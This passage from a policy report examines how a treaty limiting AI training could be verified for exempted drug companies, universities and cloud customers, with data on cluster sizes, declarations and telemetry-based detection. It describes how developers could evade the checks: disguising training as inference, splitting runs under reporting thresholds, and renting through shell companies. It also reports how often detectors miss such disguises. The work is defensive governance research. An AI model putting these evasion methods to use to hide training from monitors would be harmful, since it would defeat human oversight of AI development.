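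AlphaFold 3 and xTrimo fall in the middle band. A developer training either one after the treaty took effect would have to submit all the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Nobody can say how many such runs there would be each year, because Epoch has compute estimates for only a small subset of its models.

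The available estimates of training compute range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed for MIRI's calculation, one H100 performs 10^17 operations in under two minutes. The top of the range is about a hundredth of the compute used to train a frontier language model. Protein language models make up much of the upper end. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold.

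Villalobos and Atanasov, two Epoch researchers who compiled an earlier set of more than 360 models, found that biological models scaled up rapidly between 2017 and 2021 and then slowed. Epoch's newer analysis suggests that they slowed because progress depends more on the amount and quality of biological data than on compute. If so, few domain developers will ask for exemptions, and compute is a poor guide to what a biological model can do, including the harm it could cause.

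President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, developers covered by the order had to report on their cybersecurity, their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find dangerous behaviour) and other ways they managed risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover three of the models in the table, all of them sequence models.

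### The clusters they own

Drug companies have recently bought far more computing power than their published models use. Thomas Fuchs, Lilly's chief AI officer, told Buntz (2026), in *Lilly's Chief AI Officer on the NVIDIA alliance*, that Lilly had about eight chips for research when he joined in 2024, later had 100, and now has a supercomputer with 1,016 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips. The eight chips were probably below MIRI's monitoring limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but about two years later Lilly's supercomputer is far above it.

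Lilly uses the machine much as the fictional drug company uses its cluster. R&D World's *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change the work* reports that the company trains its own models on chemical, biological, clinical and manufacturing data. It also runs Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight language model from NVIDIA with about 550 billion parameters, and gives all its staff unlimited use of it. Fuchs defended this as "controlling our own destiny", because he does not think a private company should decide which AI research drugmakers may do, and he might also object to a treaty body deciding it.

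According to the same article, an eight-chip server of Lilly's type is rated at 72 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, and an eight-chip H100 server at 32. Each of Lilly's chips is therefore equivalent to about 2.25 H100s, and Lilly has roughly 2,300 H100-equivalents. A single server of the new type, at 18 H100-equivalents, is above MIRI's monitoring limit, so a university laboratory that buys one would have to keep it in a declared facility. The draft also treats all chips in the same place as one cluster, so a department in which ten groups each own a few chips could exceed the limit without any group noticing.

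The Swiss drug company Roche (2026) announced that it had installed 2,176 NVIDIA Blackwell chips at its own sites and had more than 3,500 including those it uses in the cloud. Bristol Myers Squibb, an American rival, is adding 576 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips (eight racks of 72) to a cluster it has run for about three years. Recursion, an American drug-discovery company, built a cluster of 504 H100s in 2024. Novo Nordisk has access to Gefion, a Danish supercomputer with 1,528 H100s that the company's controlling foundation helped fund. Universities usually have less computing power. In 2024, the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100s and Princeton announced one of 300, both large by academic standards.

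### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a developer would need to train a prohibited model with hardware it already has. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

The fictional drug company's 1,000 H100-equivalents have a breakout time to 10^24 FLOP of twelve days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues do. The table applies the same calculation to real clusters, assuming that Roche's chips are as fast as Lilly's. It counts Bristol Myers Squibb's Rubin chips as if they were Blackwell Ultra, which understates their speed, and leaves out the company's older cluster.

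| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, own sites | 4,900 | 2.4 days | 24 days |
| Eli Lilly | 2,300 | 5 days | 51 days |
| Gefion | 1,528 | 8 days | 77 days |
| Bristol Myers Squibb, new system | At least 1,300 | At most 9 days | At most 90 days |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 | 19 days | 195 days |
| Recursion | 504 | 23 days | 232 days |
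| Princeton | 300 | 39 days | 390 days |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. Lilly's machine could perform that many operations in just over two weeks.

These are close to minimum times. Scher and colleagues call 50% utilisation realistic but optimistic. At 30%, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 20 days instead of 12 to perform 10^24 FLOP, or 39 days if the developer also used 16-bit arithmetic. Manufacturers' headline numbers overstate how fast computers train models in practice. Lilly advertises more than 9,000 petaFLOPS, about four times the rate in the table. That figure counts a speedup from skipping zeros, which developers seldom use in training, and assumes that the chips never wait for data.

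Training also requires much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, because the chips constantly exchange updates. Lilly's machine is a single cluster and has those connections. Roche's 2,176 chips are spread across the United States and Europe, so a training run that used all of them would be slower, perhaps much slower. It would still be possible, since researchers have trained models across distant sites by exchanging updates less often.

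A large drug company could easily afford a 10^24 run, but most university laboratories probably could not. Epoch estimates the cost in the high millions of dollars. On MIRI's assumptions, the run takes about 281,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $840,000 at a rental price of $3 per H100 an hour. Epoch's estimate is presumably higher because it allows for less efficient training or older chips.

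Data are not scarce either. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, published about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text in 2024, roughly as much as DeepSeek used. Skill is a bigger barrier. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research their draft would restrict, and a first attempt at a large training run often fails. But companies that train their own large models employ people with many of the same skills, and each failed attempt adds only days or weeks.

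The times in the table also assume that a company stops all its other work, which its own scientists would notice. A company that cheated would more plausibly use a fraction of the machine. With a tenth of its chips, Lilly would need 51 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how the company allocates its computing. In NVIDIA's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry's Most Advanced AI Factory*, Erin Davis, who oversees research technology at Bristol Myers Squibb, describes a plan that divides the new system among fields such as molecule design and clinical applications. An inspector could compare that plan with the logs. But Davis also says that the company will open the system to every scientist and that "no one is told they have a limit", which would make an unusual job harder to spot.

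Under MIRI's draft, states would update their register of chip clusters every 90 days. In that time, Lilly could complete 17 consecutive runs of 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore relies on continuous monitoring of how the chips are used. Occasional checks on exempted developers would have to find evidence of runs that had already finished.

### What algorithmic progress does to the thresholds

The calculations so far treat 10^24 FLOP as a fixed danger level, but the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Scher and colleagues took the threefold figure from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual reductions by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

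The range makes a large difference over a few years. Suppose the treaty body caps capability at the level of a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP. The cluster of 1,000 H100s now needs twelve days to train such a model. After three years of threefold annual progress, it would need about ten hours. It would need two days at the slow end of the range and two hours at the fast end.

Later estimates disagree about which end is more likely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain in total, whereas Ho's trend implies about 22,000-fold. They concluded that most of the gain came from changes that help mainly at large scale, above all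 the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, a laboratory with 16 chips gains much less from algorithmic progress than a company with 16,000, and the threefold rule overstates how quickly small clusters become dangerous. A laboratory that fine-tunes an open-weight model still benefits from larger developers' advances, because they are already built into the base model.

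Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and they worry that another jump could come with little warning. Their draft would restrict research to try to slow progress. In an emergency, the director-general could also lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep them lower.

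Each reduction would bring more domain developers under the treaty body's supervision. If the thresholds fell threefold after one year, GraphCast would need a report and approval, and xTrimo would need a carve-out. After two years, the reporting threshold would be about 10^21 FLOP, which would include AlphaFold 2, the 2021 protein prediction model. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same pace, from 16 H100-equivalents to less than two after two years and less than one after three. At that point, Scher and colleagues note, the treaty body would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Weather and protein models would come under supervision without having become more general, because language models would need less compute to train.

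### How many actors need watching

Forethought's argument for a rule about a developer's aims depends on a threshold high enough to affect only a handful of actors. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP meets that condition for drug companies. Lilly's machine would take about 17 months to do that much computation, and the chips at Roche's own sites would take about eight months if they could work as one cluster. A company that devoted its entire computing budget to a secret project for that long would stop producing anything else.

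The argument fails at 10^24 FLOP. Any organisation with about 390 H100-equivalents could train a model with that much compute in a month, and 22 servers like Lilly's would be enough. Six of the seven clusters in the table are large enough, including one at a university. The group has also grown since Heim's 2023 estimate of about 30. Four of the clusters in the table, three of which belong to drug companies, could now reach 10^25 FLOP within three months. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that level.

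So the premise is true of today's frontier but not of the levels at which MIRI wants to stop training. Dozens of exempted developers, perhaps a few hundred, would have breakout times short enough to justify close attention. The many more with only a server or two would need months or years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and for them the treaty body could reasonably concentrate on what they fine-tune.

The largest owners would be easy to find because they advertise their computers. *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026) describes how Lilly, Roche and Bristol Myers Squibb each claimed a record within ten months. Each used a different measure, such as the most powerful machine owned and operated by a drug company, or the largest announced system combining a company's own chips with rented ones. A treaty body would need a common unit to rank them.

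A count of owners would also miss everyone who rents chips. A startup with no chips could rent 1,000 H100s for twelve days. Large companies rent too, and more than a third of the chips Roche announced are in the cloud.

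## Declarations by developers and governments

A treaty body must know who the several thousand exempted developers are before it can inspect them, and the cheapest way to find out is to require them to report on themselves. A declaration is a statement about hardware, training runs or purposes that a developer or its government files with the treaty body. The fictional drug company, for example, would declare that it owns 1,000 H100-equivalents and plans to train a protein model. If it also rented chips, the cloud company could report the rental, and its report would be stronger evidence because the drug company had no part in writing it. Registration gives a model an entry in an official register, which the developer updates as the model changes.

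### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, assesses whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by, for example, going to the store where a state says it keeps uranium and counting, weighing and sampling what is there. To test completeness, they need evidence about places the state did not declare.

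Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on checking that declarations were correct. Its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's chemical analysis pointed to several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had admitted.

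The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and they let inspectors into more places. The IAEA concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has accepted the protocol and inspectors have found no sign of undeclared activity. For most other countries, it concludes only that the declared material is in peaceful use.

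Similarly, the drug company's declaration would be incorrect if the company described a language model as a protein model, and incomplete if it left the language model out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates declared from undeclared large-scale computing. To check declared activity, inspectors would confirm that each model came from the code and data the developer named, and then test the model. To look for undeclared activity, they would account for all the computing done in known data centres and search for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, who include nearly all exempted developers.

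### The filings in MIRI's draft

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would file declarations containing information that developers supply. The table shows what the drug company's activities would require.

| What the company does | What its government files | When |
|---|---|---|
| Owns 1,000 H100-equivalents | A register entry with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected | Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then every 90 days |
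| Moves or sells chips | A notice, which the treaty body must approve | At least 14 days before |
| Trains any model above 10^22 FLOP | All the training code, all the training data and an estimate of total FLOP | Before the run starts |
| Makes small changes during such a run | A report of each change, which must be of a kind approved beforehand | When it makes the change |
| Trains a model below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing | Never |

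The chip register is the easier duty to verify, because the manufacturer has its own record of what it sold and an inspector can compare the serial numbers with the machines. Broken chips stay on the register until the treaty body certifies their destruction, so a state cannot remove working chips by reporting them as scrap.

Reporting training runs would take much more work. Even a tenth of the company's cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 28 hours. A team that trained a new version of the protein model on the whole cluster every day would file about 90 reports a quarter, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each one. An exemption for medical technology could reduce this work.

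The company might worry more about keeping its data secret than about the paperwork. The treaty body's staff would see the data only under supervision, with safeguards against copying and a log of who viewed what. But the language model is trained on unpublished laboratory reports, and the company would be showing them to an agency controlled by two governments whose drug industries compete with it.

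A university group with eight H100s has a cluster too small for the register, but it could pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, and its government would then owe the treaty body a report. If the group did not disclose this, the treaty body would have no reason to expect a report.

The FLOP estimate also comes from the developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, warns that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes in rules based on thresholds. The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and large searches for good training settings, but it does not settle whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, the drug company could train for two and a half hours, save the model, and continue training it in a new run as often as it liked, without any run being large enough to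 report. A treaty should count all the compute that has gone into a model.

### How chemical plants declare

The closest precedent for monitoring thousands of harmless organisations is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, which have very few peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities.

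States also declare more than 4,000 "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary organic chemicals on a large scale. These plants are not suspected of anything, but some could switch to making weapons. A treaty body might have to watch a similar number of exempted AI developers.

The filings reach the OPCW in five steps:

1. Each state sets up a national authority and passes a law obliging companies to give it information. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), and the law covers universities and individuals as well as companies.
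2. Each plant compares its output with a threshold. A site that makes ordinary organic chemicals must declare if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year. The threshold for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons, is 30 tonnes.
3. The company sends its figures to the national authority, in Britain through a secure online database. An "other" facility reports its name, address, main activities, rough number of plants and output within a broad band. It does not have to say which chemicals it made.
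4. The national authority combines the figures and sends them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. For the scheduled chemicals, states also declare their plans 60 or 90 days before the year begins.
5. The OPCW compares the new filings with earlier ones and selects sites to inspect.

The 30-tonne threshold is a useful model for an AI treaty because it applies extra scrutiny to a riskier kind of product without requiring anyone to prove what the company intends. A lower compute threshold for biological sequence data does the same.

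Because chemical plants declare their production in broad bands, the OPCW can identify which ones could make weapons without the plants revealing much to competitors. The equivalent for AI would be a short form that gives the number of chips, the types of data and output, the base model if there is one, and a range for the largest training run. The treaty body could then demand code and data only from developers whose forms gave it a reason to look closer.

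The number of British organisations declaring that they produced ordinary organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. An AI register would instead grow unless the treaty body raised its thresholds, because chips become faster every year.

### Late and missing returns

States often file declarations late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that had declared relevant activity for 2024. Sixty-nine (77%) met the deadline of 31 March 2025. Belgium was a day late and Kuwait almost a year late. Timeliness for 2025 looks similar so far, with 66 states on time.

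Another 11 states reported that they had nothing to declare for 2024. The other 92 members sent nothing, and the convention does not require a state without relevant plants to say so. Most of them probably have no large chemical industry, but a missing declaration could mean either that a country has no plants or that an official forgot the form. An AI treaty could easily remove some of this doubt by requiring every member to file, even if only to report that it has no clusters above the limit.

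The OPCW can notice a missing declaration when a state has filed before. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), its staff contacted eight states that had declared activity for 2022 but sent nothing for 2023. They could not spot a gap this way for a state that had never declared a plant. The OPCW's figures also slightly overstate punctuality, because it counts a whole filing as on time if any one part arrives before the deadline.

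States have slowly become more punctual. Forty-seven were late with their declarations for 2007. The OPCW's Executive Council asked members in November 2007 to file on time, yet between 34 and 44 were late for each of the next five years. The number fell to eight for 2018 and rose to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due as the Covid pandemic began. Twenty states were late for 2023, half of them by more than a month.

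States are much more punctual with declarations of future plans. Of the 39 that had Schedule 2 or 3 plants to declare for 2025, 37 filed on time. These states have more sensitive plants, and their national authorities probably have more practice. The same pattern might appear under an AI treaty, with countries that have large clusters filing on time and those with a few university machines filing late.

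Annual returns would be much too slow for AI. A chemical plant reports its January output in a filing due at the end of March the next year, almost 15 months later. In that time the drug company's cluster could complete 38 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Even the 90-day register in MIRI's draft needs better systems than the OPCW has. By 21 April 2026, the OPCW had received only 42 of 72 declarations for 2025 through the secure electronic system it introduced in 2014 (OPCW, 2026). A treaty body could hardly compare millions of chip serial numbers with manufacturers' records unless every state filed electronically.

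### Biological returns and an American experiment

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and its declarations are weaker. Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual returns, known as confidence-building measures, on high-containment laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and vaccine factories. Members agreed to these returns at a conference, and the convention itself does not require them. A small office in Geneva collects and circulates them but has no mandate to check them.

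For most of the biological convention's history, fewer than half its members filed returns. The share passed half only in the early 2020s, when about 100 of more than 180 members filed. Almost the same number of states sent the OPCW something for 2024, but a country with no chemical industry has nothing to tell the OPCW, whereas almost every country has laws or laboratories to report under the biological convention. A missing biological return therefore usually means that the government did not bother to file, and no one can force it to.

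The United States briefly required developers of biological models to submit declarations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10^23 FLOP and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies. Developers reported to the Commerce Department, with no international body involved.

The 10^23 threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer that used equal amounts of protein data and ordinary text could argue that its model fell under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. The order also required reports on computing clusters, but only those capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. Eli Lilly's supercomputer has roughly a fortieth of that capacity.

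In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning the order into a regular quarterly survey. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order therefore provides little evidence of how honestly or completely biological developers would file year after year.

### Declaring what the chips were used for

A list of chips does not show what a company did with them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies declare how they divide their compute among purposes. They wrote the scheme for frontier companies, and want those companies to shift compute from making models more capable to serving customers. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

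The company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, who ran it, when, and with what code and data. The log would link each job to any others it started. Software and staff would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, and estimate how long chips stood idle. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 projects from the second group, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would then check the disclosure.

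Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to have legal consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that a California law, SB 53, requires of frontier developers, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They think this would make directors check their companies more carefully, since few would want to sign a false statement. But they warn that executives might lie, or that employees might conspire without executives knowing.

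An exempted developer could keep the same kind of log and label each job as domain or general-purpose work. This need not add much work, because the software that schedules jobs on a shared cluster normally already records the user, the chips and the running time.

The random sample would be good at finding large violations. The drug company's cluster supplies 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 of them, or 13%. Suppose the company disguised such a run as a protein project, and an auditor drew 30 projects for the quarter at random, weighted by compute. The chance of missing the run would be 0.87^30, or about 1.5%. For a disguised job that used 1% of the cluster, the chance would be 74%. An auditor who drew the right project would still have to recognize the disguise, which would be hard with only the company's description.

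Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough against companies with strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the margin at the drug company would be about 130,000 chip-hours a quarter, or 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the limit on fine-tuning in MIRI's draft. At Eli Lilly, the margin would be slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, enough for a prohibited run. An error of 6% may be acceptable for checking that a frontier company has slowed down, but it is too large for verifying that a big drug company has trained nothing forbidden.

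They also admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely and that there are many edge cases. They therefore put any job that improves capabilities at all into the restricted category, even if it also makes models safer. The equivalent rule for exempted developers would count all training of models that read or write ordinary language as general-purpose. Auditors could apply that rule fairly consistently, and protein and weather laboratories would be largely unaffected. However, the drug company's chemistry assistant would count as general-purpose, and the company would need permission to keep improving it.

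### The cost of filing

The best evidence on how long declarations would take each developer comes from chemical plants. The US Commerce Department, which collects American declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has estimated that a company needs about five hours to complete the forms for ordinary organic chemicals and about 12 hours for Schedule 2 chemicals. If an entry in the chip register also took five hours, four updates a year would take 20 hours, which is trivial for Eli Lilly and tolerable for a university laboratory.

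The estimate is not useful for judging how much work the reports on training runs would take. A chemical company reports its address and a production range, whereas an AI developer under MIRI's draft would prepare all its code and data for outsiders to read, answer their questions and wait for approval. A small laboratory might have no one to do this except the scientists who are training the model. Delay could be the larger problem, since a run that takes three hours might wait days for two inspectors to arrive.

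### What a declaration leaves out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed these chemicals, and OPCW (2026) confirms that nothing is left of the declared material Syria gave up in 2014. The declaration was therefore largely correct about the chemicals it listed. But OPCW staff have been working on its shortcomings since 2014, and in 2017 international investigators found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Inspectors had verified that the declared stockpile was destroyed, but they could not tell whether Syria had declared all of it.

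An AI developer could do the same thing much more easily. It could truthfully declare its protein models, with all their code and data, but omit a language model it trained at weekends, and nothing in the filing would look wrong.

Declarations still help because they can be checked against other evidence. The chips on the register can perform only so many operations in a quarter, and the declared jobs and idle time should add up to that total. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring a data centre's power use to estimate how much computing it did, and re-running part of a declared job on trusted chips to see whether the results match. Declarations can also be compared with chip manufacturers' sales records, much as the OPCW can compare one state's declared exports with another's declared imports. A developer that hides a run therefore has to falsify several records and keep them consistent.

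The duty to declare also simplifies enforcement. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any unauthorised training that breaks the compute limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the treaty body would not have to prove what the developer intended. Inspectors who found an undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP could act on its size without first settling whether the model was narrow.

None of this works for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues say that showing a state has no secret project with undeclared chips is a significant challenge, and they rely on intelligence agencies and challenge inspections to find such projects. Small developers may also leave out information unintentionally, because a laboratory below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents has no cluster to register and may not know how many FLOP its last fine-tuning run used.

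The register would also miss startups that rent chips, because it lists the data centre's owner and the serial number of every chip but not the owner's customers. If a startup trained a prohibited model on rented chips and filed nothing, the cloud company would be the only other organisation with a record of the job.

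## Reports from cloud providers

A startup that rents chips cannot train a model without leaving records at the company that owns them. Cloud reporting would oblige that company, the cloud provider, to pass some of those records to its government or to the treaty body. The duty has three parts:

- customer identification, in which the provider establishes who is renting the chips and who controls that organisation;
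- workload reporting, in which the provider reports any customer whose computing passes a set amount;
- workload classification, in which the provider works out from the behaviour of its machines what kind of job the customer is running.

The idea of having cloud providers report on their customers comes from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to check who their clients are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government set a compute threshold and adjust it over time, tell providers which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report, and persuade other countries to adopt matching rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, then examined what providers could do with the technology they already had.

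Both proposals concern developers of the most powerful models. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would burden everyone else as little as possible, and Heim and colleagues expected providers to ignore the vast majority of jobs and look for customers using tens of thousands of chips. Providers would therefore ignore most exempted developers. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a run reaches their reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP after about 2,800 chip-hours, which cost roughly $8,400 at $3 per H100-hour. Many university groups could pay for that from an ordinary grant.

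### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. The table summarises what they found.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Hardly at all |
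| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, probably at the cost of slower computing |
| Chip measurements | How busy the processor and memory are | Partly, probably at the cost of slower computing |
| Code, data and settings | Training data, model design | Providers normally cannot see these |

Billing records are the most dependable data a cloud provider can report, because a customer has to order and pay for real chips. Suppose a startup rents 100 H100s for ten days, or 24,000 chip-hours, for about $72,000. In 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would perform 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP at half capacity and 1.7 × 10^23 at full capacity. The provider therefore knows that the job could have passed 10^22 FLOP and could not have reached 10^24. It cannot tell from the invoice alone whether the startup passed 10^23, the draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning.

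Measuring the chips would narrow that range, and some operators already do. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a large academic cluster that records each chip's power use every second and matches it to the name of the job. Users could opt their jobs out of the study.

Heim and colleagues conclude that a cloud provider cannot verify the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code or files. Cloud reporting therefore cannot establish that a model is narrow. It can establish that a run took place, roughly how large it was and who paid for it, and a treaty body needs those facts to check whether developers' declarations are complete.

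The simplest way to use cloud providers' reports would be to compare the chip-hours a developer rents with the chip-hours it declared. Heim and colleagues suggest that, before supplying chips for a large run, a provider could demand proof that the developer has notified the government. Under a treaty, the developer would give the provider the reference number of its declaration, and the provider would check that the rental roughly fits the declared run, without having to judge the science. A customer that had no declaration, or that rented five times the chip-hours it declared, would go on a list.

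Cloud providers can check how much compute a customer uses more easily than they can check who the customer is. A cheating developer could rent through a shell company. Heim and colleagues point to the extra checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns them. They think this is practical because few customers need frontier-scale compute. Such checks would be excessive for thousands of biology groups spending $8,400 each. Providers would probably have to accept a university's confirmation that each group exists, and check ownership only for customers who approach 10^24 FLOP.

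### Telling training from inference

Running a finished model, called inference, means passing data forward through its layers. In training, the chips also work backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then update the parameters. So training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computing as running the model on them, and the extra steps affect how the chips draw power.

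The difference between training and inference would matter to a treaty body because the draft treaty limits training but lets people keep using existing models. A drug company that rents 1,000 H100s for a year buys 8.8 million chip-hours, enough for 31 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, and it may spend nearly all of them answering its chemists' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says such a customer would need to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In this example, the company would have to account for about 97% of its hours before inspectors could rule out a single prohibited run.

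Several recent experiments have tested how well outside measurements can identify what chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips report anyway, including temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. It covered 162 different jobs on nine chip models, including language models, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of training and mistaking 3.06% of other jobs for training.

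They then spent five rounds disguising training as something else and retraining the classifier on each new disguise. In the last round, the person hiding the training could study the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the attempts that used a disguise it had not seen. The lowest rate was for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra parameters, a cheap method that a drug company would naturally choose for its chemistry assistant. An honest company has no reason to disguise this training, but the classifier is weakest on the method that exempted developers are most likely to use to break the rules.

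In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured a chip from the outside, with a probe clamped around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The four ways they tried to disguise training slowed it by 28% to 69%. Fine-tuning that adds extra parameters, mixed with inference, was again the hardest to detect. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of it, depending on the model, and at least 98% once they added a check for the brief dip in power as the chip updates its parameters. They tested only a single chip in a laboratory, and a provider would have to detect the same patterns across hundreds.

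*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply can detect AI training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging updates about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. In simulations, a detector that tracked this cycle found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it still caught 87% of runs that used the best disguise. In a small test, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard. The simulations used a mathematical model of a data centre because operators keep real measurements private.

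The experiments are encouraging for a treaty that bans training in a particular building, but they help much less with exempted developers, who are allowed to train. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that where an agreement permits fine-tuning or small runs, their detector will pick those up too. They also acknowledge that a power meter gives only a weak limit on how much computing a run used if the operator is trying to hide it.

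There is less evidence that cloud providers can tell which kind of model a customer is training, which is what a treaty body would really want to know. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. A more recent system called WAVE identifies families of inference job with 87% to 93% accuracy, according to Rahman and Tajdari, but its measurements make a job take at least 13 times as long. Even a perfect classifier of this sort would reveal only the model's design, and protein language models and chatbots are commonly both transformers that differ in their training data. None of the three 2026 experiments tested whether the two could be told apart.

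Scher and Thiergart, who doubt that power readings alone could catch a well-resourced state, prefer a physical restriction. A provider could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text but not the updates that chips exchange in training, so the group could not efficiently join a larger run. A domain developer might accept this restriction in exchange for its exemption, because 128 chips are plenty for most protein models. But 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so the provider would also have to limit how long anyone kept them.

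### Four hundred false alarms

Even an accurate screening system would flag mostly innocent developers. Suppose cloud providers report 20,000 runs by exempted developers in a year, five from each of 4,000 developers, and ten of those runs break the rules. If the treaty body's screening catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate runs, it will flag nine or ten violations and about 400 legitimate runs. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy rates are probably generous, because no one has shown a method for spotting a general-purpose model from cloud records.

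The screen catches nine or ten of the ten violations, but it also flags 2% of the 19,990 legitimate runs, or about 400. About one in 43 flagged runs is therefore a violation. The table shows results under other assumptions.

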